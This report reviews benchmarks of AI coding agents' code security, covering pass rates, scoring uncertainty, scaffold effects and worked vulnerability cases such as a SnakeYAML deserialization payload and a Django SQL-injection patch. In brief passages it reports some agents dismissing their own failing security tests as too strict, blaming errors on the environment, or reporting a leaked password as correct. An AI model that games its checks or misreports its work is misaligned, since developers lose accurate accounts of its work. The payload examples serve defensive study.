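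The benchmark's 450 tasks also measure a model's score less precisely than 450 unrelated tasks would, because each vulnerability appears in three tasks of different sizes and a model's results on those three tend to agree. Treating all the tasks as independent gives Claude's score a margin of error of 4.0 points, but grouping the three tasks for each vulnerability raises it to 5.8 points, about what 215 independent tasks would give.

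Some score differences are larger than their margin of error. For example, Kimi-K3 scored 8.7 points below Claude, and the margin of error for that difference is about 7 points.

Agents also give different results when they repeat the same tasks. Compagna ran one agent ten times on 20 SusVibes tasks. Its functional pass rate varied from 85% to 100% and its joint pass rate from 25% to 35%, with six borderline tasks causing all the variation. On two tasks that it had previously solved securely, the agent produced secure solutions in only 60% of the new runs. Compagna concludes that scores on the full benchmark are uncertain by at least 2 to 3 points. The 4.6-point margin for Claude 4 Sonnet already includes this variation and the luck of which tasks the benchmark contains.

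Running each task several times reduces the effect of variation between runs on the score, but only adding more tasks reduces the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

### Changes between versions

SusVibes had 200 tasks when Zhao and colleagues first published it in December 2025 and has 186 in the current version. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent had the highest functional pass rate in both, but its scores changed. Compagna's results for the same system add two more sets of numbers:

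| Source | Tasks | Working edits | Working and secure edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, first version | 200 | 122 (61.0%) | 21 (10.5%) |
| Zhao and colleagues, current version | 186 | 106 (57.0%) | 22 (11.8%) |
| Compagna, original tasks | 200 | 110 (55.0%) | 15 (7.5%) |
| Compagna, without 21 faulty tasks | 179 | 99 (55.3%) | 14 (7.8%) |

The five engineers' review of the security tests reduced the number of tasks from 200 to 186. Zhao and colleagues now also delete the Git history. They corrected the labels for the kind of flaw each task involves, which is probably why the number of kinds rose from 77 to 79 even though there are fewer tasks.

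Removing 14 tasks can't fully explain the new scores. The number of working edits fell by 16, so at least two edits to the remaining tasks must have changed from working to not working. The number of edits that were both working and secure rose by one, so at least one edit to the remaining tasks must have newly met both criteria. The revised security tests could explain that gain because they accept a wider range of safe solutions, but they can't explain the lost working edits, which depend on the functional tests. A new run of the agent could explain both changes.

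Mixing scores from different versions of the benchmark can give a wrong impression of progress, even though the differences between versions are small compared with the sampling error. Compagna compares the best joint pass rate on 179 tasks, 17.3% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, with the 12.5% that Claude 4 Sonnet reached in OpenHands on the original 200, and concludes that security has barely improved. But in Compagna's own runs on the 179 tasks, the two models carried over from the original study, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored at most 7.8%, less than half of GPT-5.4's score. Those runs did not include OpenHands, the scaffold used for the 12.5% result, so the real improvement may be between what these two comparisons suggest.

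The scaffold and other test conditions can affect scores more than the model version does. Compagna measured a functional pass rate of 62.6% and a joint pass rate of 17.3% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, while the paper on counterexample-grounded feedback reports 93% and 28% for the same model in OpenCode. The gap in functional pass rates is far too large to be sampling error, so neither pair of rates measures GPT-5.4 independently of the system around it.

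## How often working features are vulnerable

In tests from autumn 2026, between 43% and 82% of the features that agents got working were vulnerable, depending on the agent and the test. Every feature in these tests is one that a developer once built insecurely, so the share is probably lower in everyday work.

### The newest results

Endor Labs keeps a leaderboard of agents on the SusVibes tasks. The latest entry is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which the company tested in November 2026. The other rows in this table come from two posts of September 2026:

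| Model and scaffold | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Conditional security rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |

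Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* describes the new model as level with Fable 5.1 on security. That judgment depends on how the company treats remembered code. It discarded 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the developers' fix from its training, compared with 17 for Fable 5.1, and it counts every discarded solution as a failure. Without the discarded runs, Fable 5.2 produced a working and secure feature in 48% to 57% of the remaining runs, and Fable 5.1 in 37% to 41%. These are ranges because some discarded runs may belong to the 21 faulty tasks that don't count towards the score. Fable 5.2 may therefore be better than Fable 5.1 at writing secure code that it doesn't remember, but the comparison is rough because the tasks it remembers could be harder or easier than the others.

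GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 have almost the same conditional security rate, even though they come from different companies and run in different scaffolds. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) suggests that this looks more like a property of the problem than a weakness of one model. But each rate is based on about 150 working features, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the close match could easily be luck. Fable 5.2's higher rate also makes a ceiling near 42% less likely.

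Secure and vulnerable versions of a working feature can differ only in the order of two lines, as in one task that Fable 5.1 solved securely. In the compiler for the programming language Vyper, the agent had to write code that copies an array's data before updating its recorded length. If the compiler updates the length first, an assignment that uses the array's own elements is checked against the wrong length, and the program can write outside the array. Haynes notes that every functional test still passes when the two lines are swapped.

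*Last Secure Code Benchmark*, published in October 2026, covers more languages but slightly older models:

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Conditional security rate | Secure at all three task sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
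| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Of the six models' 2,347 working edits, 1,773 (76%) failed the security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which appear in both tables, have much higher functional pass rates on LSCBench, but about 30% of their working features were secure on each benchmark. This agreement makes the figure more credible, because different researchers built the two benchmarks from different vulnerabilities.

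Of LSCBench's 450 tasks, 252 were not secured by any of the six models, and only 19 were secured by all six. For 57 of the 150 vulnerabilities, no model wrote a secure version at any task size. At least one model secured each of the other 198 tasks, compared with 113 for Claude Fable 5 alone. The researchers conclude that a group of models, or a second model reviewing the first one's work, would cover more than any single agent.

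This is plausible, but the figure of 198 tasks overstates the benefit, because someone would have to pick out the secure version without the hidden tests. Six runs of the same model would also together solve more tasks securely than one run does. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how much is due to differences between the models and how much to luck.

### Why the scores do not form a trend

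In 2025, the best system that Chen and colleagues tested on SecureVibeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, had a joint pass rate of 23.8%. A year later, Claude Fable 5 had 25.1% on LSCBench. These rates come from different benchmarks, so the small gap between them isn't evidence that agents barely improved.

But SecureVibeBench contains only memory errors in C and C++, the kind of flaw that agents avoid best. On LSCBench's memory-safety tasks alone, Claude Fable 5 reached 39%. This comparison is still not like for like, since LSCBench is weighted towards difficult vulnerabilities and SecureVibeBench leaves out the most complex changes.

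Wang and colleagues' results on RealSec-bench look far worse, but mostly because the code didn't work. They tested five older models, which wrote single Java functions without being able to build or run them. The best functional pass rate was 16.2%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no model's joint pass rate reached 6% with a single attempt.

Scores on the same tasks can also change without any change in the agent. Endor Labs originally decided whether an edit was secure by comparing the number of failed tests with the number allowed, without checking which tests had failed. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) gives an example from the image library Pillow. The rule allowed three failures and the edit had two, so the edit counted as secure, although one of the two was the security test.

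After Compagna corrected this rule and began discounting remembered solutions, GPT-5.4's joint pass rate in Codex rose from 17.3% to 21.8%, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in Codex also fell, from 23.5% in July (Compagna, 2026, *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol*) to 20.1% in the September comparison. That is six fewer secure features, and confirmed copying accounts for at most one of them.

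Scores that share the same scaffold, tasks and marking rules give a better picture of progress. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. GPT-6 Astra's functional pass rate was 14.5 points higher and its joint pass rate 14.0 points higher, with 61 secure features out of 179 compared with 36. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gain. Claude Fable 5.1 improved on Claude Fable 5 by more.

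These gains don't fully fit the common claim that security has stood still while coding ability has improved. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov, funded by the security company Checkmarx, that tested four models from the first half of 2026 on 200 tasks from SusVibes and an older benchmark, CyberSecEval. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but solved only 24% to 36% securely. Models released later that summer narrowed this large gap in relative terms. About 42% of their working features were secure, compared with about 30% for the models they replaced.

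### Which flaws agents avoid

The researchers behind LSCBench sorted its vulnerabilities into eight families. This table combines the results of all six models:

| Family | What an attacker can do | Vulnerabilities | Joint pass rate | Conditional security rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Make the program read or write memory it shouldn't, or crash it | 24 | 34.3% | 44.2% |
| Path and file handling | Read or plant files outside the permitted folder | 24 | 24.3% | 27.2% |
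| Injection | Slip commands into text that the program passes to a shell, database or browser | 40 | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Deserialization | Make the program create harmful objects while loading data | 7 | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Access control | See or change things without permission | 24 | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| Input validation and limits | Send malformed or excessive input that the program can't handle | 16 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
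| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch something the attacker can't reach directly | 7 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Information exposure | Read private data that the program includes in its output | 8 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

The two lowest rates come from 3 successes in 126 attempts and 1 success in 144. Each family contains only seven or eight different vulnerabilities, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between these two families and the others is too wide to dismiss.

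The joint pass rate was 30.0% in C and 10.4% in PHP, largely because the two languages' tasks contain different kinds of flaw.

### Local checks and unstated policies

According to *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, agents include defences that are part of writing good code, such as checking that a list isn't empty, but miss those that depend on a policy nobody stated, such as which files a server may read or which data it should keep private. Deciding on such a policy requires thinking about who will use the program and how.

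This explanation fits the task from the image library libheif, where five of the six models handled an empty list safely. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a loop that stops when the list is empty, and it never mentioned an attack in the record of its work. The check protects the program, but a programmer who only wanted to avoid crashes would also add it.

A server-side request forgery task from LocalAI, a program that runs AI models on a user's own server, went very differently. Users install a model by giving the address of its description. An address that begins with "file://" refers to a file on the server's disk. The specification required agents to remove this prefix, follow any symbolic links (files that point to other files) and read the resulting file.

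All six models wrote code that let an attacker read any file on the disk, including the system's list of user accounts. The developers' fix adds one check that the file is inside the folder for models. GPT-5.6-Sol tested its code before submitting it, but only with files inside that folder, so its tests could not reveal the problem.

The information exposure task comes from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. Agents had to write a few settings, including a password. Labels on each setting control whether syft prints it. GLM-5.3 labelled the new settings in the same style as the neighbouring ones, so the password appeared in debugging output and in the component lists that users publish. The other five models chose the same labels. Claude Fable 5 ran the program, confirmed that the settings appeared in the output, and reported this as correct.

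This case is weaker evidence than it appears because, under the specification, this group of settings appears in both kinds of output, although the labels were not specified. An agent could reasonably read that as an instruction to print everything in the group. A person who knew one of the settings was a password might have questioned the instruction, but a user who made the same request would be partly to blame.

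A second experiment gives better support for the researchers' explanation. A reminder to write secure code helped with most vulnerability families, but information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom. If agents had forgotten to apply defences they already associated with these tasks, the reminder should have helped there too.

The need for a policy explains the middle of the table less well. Access control depends almost entirely on rules about who may do what, yet agents secured 18.3% of attempts in that category. They avoided operating-system command injection in 34.7% of attempts but code injection, where the program runs an attacker's text as code, in only 4.9%. Both flaws come from how the program handles outside text, so the need for a policy doesn't obviously explain the difference. LocalAI's missing check is also much like the one that prevents path traversal,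 which agents avoided in 23.1% of attempts.

Agents sometimes write secure code on purpose. In the task where a Java service runs the system's mount command, Claude Fable 5 passed the parts of the command as a list and wrote a comment explaining that this stops stored values from injecting commands. GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also used a list. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 built a single string for a shell, which left the service open to attack.

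Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Lagonsin reports that the models in Kabanov's study could often name the right defence when asked. In several cases, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. In the syft task, no model mentioned that the setting was a password, so the failure came earlier, when the agent should have noticed the risk.

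More of the results may fit a simpler rule, which is that agents tend to write code in the usual way, so the result is secure when the usual way is safe. Programmers normally check a list before using its first item, which is safe, but they also label a new setting like the ones beside it, which can be unsafe. This rule is a guess from a handful of cases, and testing it would require measuring how common the safe and unsafe versions are in existing code.

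### An import feature that runs an attacker's code

An unsafe default can lead a careful agent to write vulnerable code. Kimi-K3's YAML import feature passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 used the default parser of the Java library SnakeYAML to read the uploaded files, and that parser creates an object of any class a file names.

A file names a class with a tag that begins with two exclamation marks:

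```
Ordinary file:   timeout: 30
Hostile file:    !!java.io.FileWriter [name of a file]
```

The parser returns the name "timeout" with the value 30 for the ordinary file. When the default parser reads the hostile file, it creates a FileWriter, a Java object that opens a file for writing. Creating the object also creates the file on the server, so the attack succeeds during parsing, before the rest of the program can inspect and reject the result.

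The security tests tried this with four archives. Three created a file on the server, using two Java classes and two ways of writing the tag. The fourth used a Java class to make the server contact an address controlled by the tests. Attackers have used the same class to make a server download and run their own program. All four attacks worked on Kimi-K3's code.

Kimi-K3 had tested its work thoroughly in other respects. It found that the program would report a successful import of zero files when given a corrupt archive, and it changed how the program opened archives so that users would see an error instead. It tested files that an honest user might upload, including a damaged one, but none that an attacker might write.

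Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used SafeConstructor, which rejects such tags. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 used the default parser, as Kimi-K3 did, and failed the same four tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also used the default parser, but its code did not compile.

The safe version needs only a small change in one place and no knowledge of how a company will run the program. Under the paper's distinction, this is closer to a local check than to an unstated policy, but four of the six models missed it.

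### Larger tasks and longer work

Agents might be expected to write safer code when they only have to fill a gap in an existing program, since the surrounding code shows them how the project works. On LSCBench they didn't:

| What the agent writes | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Conditional security rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing functions | 93.2% | 21.7% | 23.2% |
| Whole files | 87.8% | 19.4% | 22.2% |
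| A large part of the repository | 79.8% | 22.7% | 28.4% |

Agents completed larger tasks less often, but the working features they produced were at least as likely to be secure as those from smaller tasks. The researchers suggest that an agent filling a gap in old code is more likely to reproduce the original design, including its vulnerability, while an agent building a whole module chooses its own design and checks.

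The evidence for this is weaker than the paper implies. Its own figures show that the joint pass rate fell from the smallest tasks to the largest for three of the six models, although the paper states that it stayed level or rose for all of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 22.7% to 16.0%, GLM-5.3 from 24.7% to 22.0% and Qwen3.8-Max from 22.7% to 21.3%.

Most of the apparent benefit comes from GPT-5.6-Sol. The fairest comparison uses the 52 vulnerabilities for which all six models produced working code at every size. GPT-5.6-Sol secured 12 of these when it filled in functions and 22 when it rebuilt a large part of the repository. The other five models averaged 26% at both sizes. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced original code from memory, which may be easier when the surrounding code is still there. The results support the conclusion that filling in functions was no safer than rebuilding a large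 part of the repository, but they don't show that agents in general write safer code when they have more freedom.

Working longer didn't reliably help either. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest steps of the five models in Claude Code and secured the most tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many steps. Haynes reports that on the SusVibes tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher joint pass rate than Claude Opus 5 while making 42 tool calls per task, compared with 75 for Opus 5.

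In other comparisons, though, slower systems did better. GPT-6 Astra took about 1.8 times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and secured many more tasks. On SecureVibeBench, most systems with an above-average joint pass rate also took longer than average. We can learn little about the effect of extra steps from comparing different models, because a better model may need fewer steps or make better use of many.

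Comparing attempts by the same model is more informative. For most models and task sizes on LSCBench, the secure attempts took about as many steps as the working but vulnerable ones, though Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 took noticeably more steps on their secure solutions to the largest tasks. Difficult tasks may need more steps and also be harder to secure, which could hide a real benefit from taking more steps. But in Kabanov's study, which varied the effort directly, asking a model to reason harder did not improve security.

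Kimi-K3's work on the import feature suggests why. Taking more steps helps if the agent uses them to look for ways to misuse its code, but the extra checks Kimi-K3 wrote tested only ordinary use.

### How models fail differently

The security experts who read failed LSCBench attempts found different habits in each model:

- **Kimi-K3** did what the specification listed and little else. When its own tests revealed a possible security problem, it sometimes decided that the test was too strict and left the code alone.
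- **GLM-5.3** tended to allow everything when the specification was unclear. Some of its programs contained security checks that nothing ever called.
- **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** made more basic mistakes, such as using the wrong version of a library's functions or writing validation code that validated nothing. It often blamed errors on the environment instead of running the project's build scripts.
- **Qwen3.8-Max** wrote first and ran the code later. Many of its failures were programs that froze or became extremely slow on certain inputs.
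- **Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol** often repeated vulnerable code they remembered.

These descriptions help reviewers decide what to look for, but the same habits may be just as common in attempts that produced secure code.

The models also had different strengths. Qwen3.8-Max had the highest joint pass rate on memory safety, at 42%, while GPT-5.6-Sol led on injection and access control. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the fewest tasks overall but secured 28% of those in Go, nearly twice the rate of any other model.

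Zhao and colleagues found similar variety among 2025 models on SusVibes. Kimi K2 was better at avoiding cryptographic flaws and Gemini 3 Pro at enforcing access control. When they divided the access-control tasks by type of application, Claude 4 Sonnet did better on developer tools, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on data science and AI projects. Each of these groups contained very few tasks, so these last differences may not hold in a larger sample.

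### How the scaffold changes the result

The SusVibes experiments combined four models with three scaffolds. Each cell gives the functional pass rate followed by the joint pass rate:

| Scaffold | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0% / 11.8% | 37.1% / 12.9% | 21.5% / 5.4% | 18.3% / 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 53.2% / 11.8% | 50.5% / 10.8% | 36.0% / 9.1% | 19.9% / 8.1% |
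| Claude Code | 41.4% / 5.9% | 34.9% / 6.5% | 40.3% / 8.6% | 12.9% / 3.8% |

No scaffold was best for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet did worst in Claude Code, even though Anthropic makes both, while Kimi K2 completed nearly twice as many tasks in Claude Code as in SWE-agent. Gemini 3 Pro completed more tasks in OpenHands than in SWE-agent, but fewer of its solutions were secure.

On the tasks that every scaffold solved, Zhao and colleagues found that 23.3% of SWE-agent's solutions were secure, compared with 20.1% of OpenHands's and 17.4% of Claude Code's. The differences are small, and scaffolds change with every release, so this ranking doesn't show how the current versions compare.

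Newer results show the same pattern more clearly. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, as of June 2026, GPT-5.5 produced working code for 84.9% of tasks in the scaffold Cursor and 62.6% in Codex, but code that was both working and secure for 24.0% and 22.4%. The model completed 40 more tasks in Cursor than in Codex, but only three more with code that was also secure. Claude Opus 4.8 completed nearly as many tasks in Claude Code as in Cursor, but it produced working and secure code for 14.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.7% in Cursor.

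Scaffolds sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to security. On SecureVibeBench, the average joint pass rate for working and secure code was 14.3% in SWE-agent, 13.9% in OpenHands and 6.7% in Aider. Chen and colleagues found that Aider often loaded too many files at once. In one task from the text-rendering library HarfBuzz, it tried to load 13 files into Claude Sonnet 4.5's input, exceeded the model's limit and returned nothing. With the same model, SWE-agent and OpenHands read the files gradually and produced working, secure edits.

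Chen and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, where it completed 48.6% of the tasks, slightly more than the 46.7% in SWE-agent. But more of its working edits there were vulnerable or suspicious, so its joint pass rate was lower. A programmer who chose the scaffold that produced more working features would have chosen the less secure one.

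## How often ordinary bug fixes add vulnerabilities

Agents write vulnerable code much less often when the task wasn't chosen for its security risks. Sajadi and colleagues examined patches for the issues in SWE-bench. These issues are bug reports and requests that users posted on GitHub. Depending on the system, between 0.1% and 0.6% of the issues led to a patch with a confirmed new vulnerability.

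### The audit of SWE-bench patches

Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, wrote patches for all 21,294 issues without tools. The researchers gave it each issue and the files the developers had changed to resolve it, and it returned complete new versions of those files. GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, did the same for the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set. The researchers also downloaded four agents' published patches for the test set and collected the developers' own patches.

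| Source of the patches | Issues | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Issues affected | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 | 0.62% |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 | 0.06% |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 | 0.48% |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 | 0.35% |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 | 0.17% |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 | 0.13% |
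| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 | 0.09% |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 | 0.09% |

Of Llama's 1,440 new warnings, 185 passed the vote among the three static analysis tools. A researcher read those 185 and rejected 50 as harmless, leaving 135 vulnerabilities.

The developers' patches produced almost as many warnings, 1,398, but only 17 passed the vote and 12 remained after the reading. The elevenfold gap between Llama and the developers therefore comes almost entirely from the vote, which may have been biased in the developers' favor. Semgrep gave 323 warnings about Llama's code and only 9 about the developers', so a flaw in a developer's patch had little chance of getting a second vote. Of the six real flaws that the researchers found in their sample of discarded warnings, four were in developers' patches. The raw totals are also doubtful, since the paper's counts for the three tools add up to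 only 1,105 for the developers, not 1,398.

Llama probably added more vulnerabilities than the developers did, but the factor of eleven is uncertain. Llama also had more chances to add them, because it had to write out whole files and could change code unrelated to the bug.

On the test set, only OpenHands had clearly more affected issues than the developers, with 11 against their 2. If each of those 13 issues were equally likely to come from either, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The difference between SWE-agent's 4 issues and the developers' 2 could easily be chance.

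None of these systems represents the large models of late 2026. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the same year, and SWE-agent ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. GPT-5.4 nano is newer but very small.

### Why the rates are so low

In the autumn 2026 tests of security-sensitive features, 43% to 82% of working features were vulnerable. Those percentages cover only working code, but the audit scanned every patch, including those that didn't fix the bug. The four agents resolved 22% to 34% of the issues, so most of their patches did not work.

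This difference explains little of the gap. OpenHands resolved about 674 issues, so even if all 11 of its affected issues were among them, only 1.6% of its working patches would be vulnerable. The same calculation gives at most about 0.5% for each of the other three agents.

The method of detection matters more. A feature benchmark tests each program with an attack that the benchmark's builders know can work, while the audit's static analysis and vote miss many flaws. But even if the audit caught only one vulnerability in ten, Llama's true rate would still be about 6%.

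Most of the gap is therefore probably due to differences in the tasks, since the feature benchmarks contain only risky ones. An ordinary bug fix may correct a calculation or an error message in code that is of no use to an attacker, and a small fix leaves the project's existing protections in place. An agent that often adds vulnerabilities when changing login code can therefore add very few in most other work.

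### A Django fix that bypasses Django

One of OpenHands' vulnerable patches shows how an ordinary bug can become a security problem. Django lets developers forbid two rows in a database table from having the same name, even if the capitalization differs. They can also choose the sort order of the index that enforces this rule. When someone submits a form, Django searches the table for a row with the same name.

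The bug was that Django copied the sort order into this search. In simplified form:

```
Broken search:   ... WHERE LOWER(name) DESC = 'ann'
Correct search:  ... WHERE LOWER(name) = 'ann'
```

DESC means "in descending order" and isn't valid inside a comparison, so the database rejected the query. Django's developers fixed this by removing the sort order before building the comparison. They left the rest to the part of Django that normally writes database queries safely.

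OpenHands bypassed that part and assembled the query as text:

```
condition = quoted(field_name) + " = %s"
query     = "SELECT 1 FROM " + table + " WHERE " + condition
run query, sending the submitted values separately
```

The submitted values are safe because the database receives them separately and never treats them as commands, but the field name becomes part of the query. An attacker who controls that name may be able to add their own commands, which is SQL injection. Both Bandit and Semgrep flagged the code.

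The flaw is less dangerous than it sounds because field names in such a rule normally come from the website's own developers, so an attack needs a site that lets outsiders supply them. OpenHands' code also puts the name in quotation marks, which would probably stop the paper's sample attack, although a name containing a quotation mark might still work. Sajadi and colleagues counted the flaw because they assumed an attacker could control any function's input.

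Llama also replaced safe mechanisms with simpler ones. When asked to improve a project's password hashing, it did not use the existing Argon2 method, which is deliberately slow, and wrote a new one based on SHA-256, a fast function. It also wrote a password check that used MD5, which is even weaker. In the quantum computing project Qiskit, it used eval() to run users' text as Python code, whereas the developers had strictly cleaned that text first. Command injection was the most common flaw in Llama's patches, with 79 cases, followed by running text as code in this way, with 39.

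No agent fixing an issue introduced the same type of flaw in the same file as the developers who had fixed it. The researchers conclude that agents add new risks instead of repeating people's mistakes. The evidence for this is weak, because the developers introduced only two flaws on the test set.

### Sprawling patches and incomplete reports

Three issues, two from Django and one from the testing tool pytest, account for 35 of OpenHands' 44 vulnerabilities. In all three, the agent rewrote or reimplemented large parts of the software. One patch for Django was more than 500,000 lines long. The other eight affected issues account for only nine vulnerabilities, so the number of affected issues, 11, is a better measure of how often OpenHands adds vulnerabilities than the total of 44.

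Vulnerable patches generally touched more files:

| System | Mean files changed, vulnerable patches | Mean files changed, all patches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 344.3 | 11.4 |
| SWE-agent | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| HoneyComb | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A few very large patches dominate the OpenHands average, but a rank-based comparison, which they can't dominate, also shows a strong association. The association is weak for Llama, and the other three agents have only two to four affected issues each.

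This doesn't show that broad edits cause vulnerabilities, because a difficult bug may both require changes to many files and be hard to fix safely. The vote also makes this result more likely, because a patch that changes many files has more chances to pass it. Sajadi and colleagues suggest limiting patch size, but they did not test whether this would make patches safer.

The number of lines in a patch was a poor predictor of whether it was vulnerable. Llama's vulnerable patches were shorter than average, at 1,740 lines of Python compared with 2,218. Llama wrote out complete files, so these counts mainly reflect file length. Project size and complexity had no clear association with vulnerabilities either.

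The evidence about bug reports is more limited. Of the 101 bug reports that led to a vulnerable Llama patch, 60% did not describe the expected behaviour and 35% gave no steps for reproducing the bug. But the researchers labelled only the issues with vulnerable patches, so ordinary bug reports may be just as incomplete. They checked every issue automatically for code examples, which appeared in about 47% of the issues with vulnerable Llama patches and 59% of all issues. This association is also very weak. OpenHands added vulnerabilities in response to six bug reports, all of which described the problem, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce it.

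The audit covers honest reports, but other researchers have shown that deliberately misleading ones can lead agents to add vulnerabilities.

### When the bug is itself a vulnerability

When a bug is itself a vulnerability, a failed repair leaves users exposed even if it adds no new vulnerability. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on repairing 353 vulnerabilities. Language models wrote the programs, put vulnerabilities in them and wrote attacks to test the repairs. The programs are in six programming languages and typically have about 1,000 lines in 28 files.

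Each task contains at least three vulnerabilities. The agent has to find them without knowing how many there are or where. It succeeds only if its patch blocks every attack in the hidden tests and the program still works.

No combination of model and scaffold succeeded in more than 30% of attempts. GLM-5.3 did best, with 28.3% with the Terminus-2 scaffold and 26.9% with mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 26.1% and 25.2%, respectively.

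These rates understate the quality of the repairs because they count only programs in which everything was fixed. The tests also give partial scores out of 100. The programs averaged 44.5 before repair, and between 50.9 and 76.4 after it, depending on the agent. Kimi-K3 had the highest average, although GLM-5.3 completed more repairs.

The rates also depend on how hard the researchers made the tasks. SecProbe uses a statistical model, also common in school and university testing, to estimate the chance that an agent completes a repair:

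```
chance of success  =  1 / (1 + exp(−α × (θ − β)))
```

Here θ is the agent's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and α is how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. A task that every agent solves or every agent fails can't show which agent is better. The system therefore looks for tasks whose difficulty matches the agents' abilities, and generates new ones where it has too few.

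To test whether they could control the difficulty, Luo and colleagues built 30 sets of easy, medium and hard versions of the same kind of task. GPT-5.6-Sol fully repaired 44.0% of the easy versions, 27.3% of the medium ones and 13.3% of the hard ones. Because repair rates depend on the difficulty the researchers choose, the main results can be used to compare agents but not to estimate how many real vulnerabilities they can repair.

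Most failed repairs left part of the problem in place. The researchers sorted 253 unsuccessful patches by the main reason for failure:

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent protected some affected functions or paths but not others | 37.9% |
| It misjudged the cause or changed the wrong code | 22.9% |
| It missed a rule of the application, such as who may do what | 20.6% |
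| It broke something that had worked | 9.5% |
| Other or unclear | 9.1% |

In one task, a program was supposed to give files only to registered callers. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped callers from reaching files outside the permitted folder. But it left an exception for any caller whose name began with "public-", so an unregistered caller named "public-guest" could still read a restricted file.

An agent's own test can also pass for the wrong reason. Another program accepted changes to its settings only if the request carried the settings' current version number and a nonce, a code that should work only once. Claude Opus 4.8 repaired other checks but did not make the program reject used nonces. It then tested its work by sending the same request twice. The program refused the second request because the first had changed the version number, so the test did not show whether a used nonce would be rejected.

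The program rejected the second request because its version number was out of date after the first request, not because the nonce had already been used. When the researchers sent the used nonce with the current version number, the program accepted it and changed a setting from 22 to 99. A better test would have changed only the condition it was meant to check.

Some incomplete repairs also passed the benchmark's hidden tests. A language model rated each of 353 patches twice, and a security expert examined the 41 on which the two ratings differed widely. The expert found 8 incomplete repairs among the 100 patches that had passed the tests. The true number could be higher, because the expert did not examine the other patches.

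### Evidence from real projects

In real projects, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that developers can correct, reject or merge into the program. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, found 1,293 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 from agents. Developers merged these less often than other agent pull requests and took longer to review them.

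Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* that many flawed pull requests were merged despite that extra care. Recurring flaws included injection, path traversal and text searches that become extremely slow on certain inputs. The researchers searched a similar number of pull requests but found only 675 related to security, which shows how much such counts depend on the definition of "security-related".

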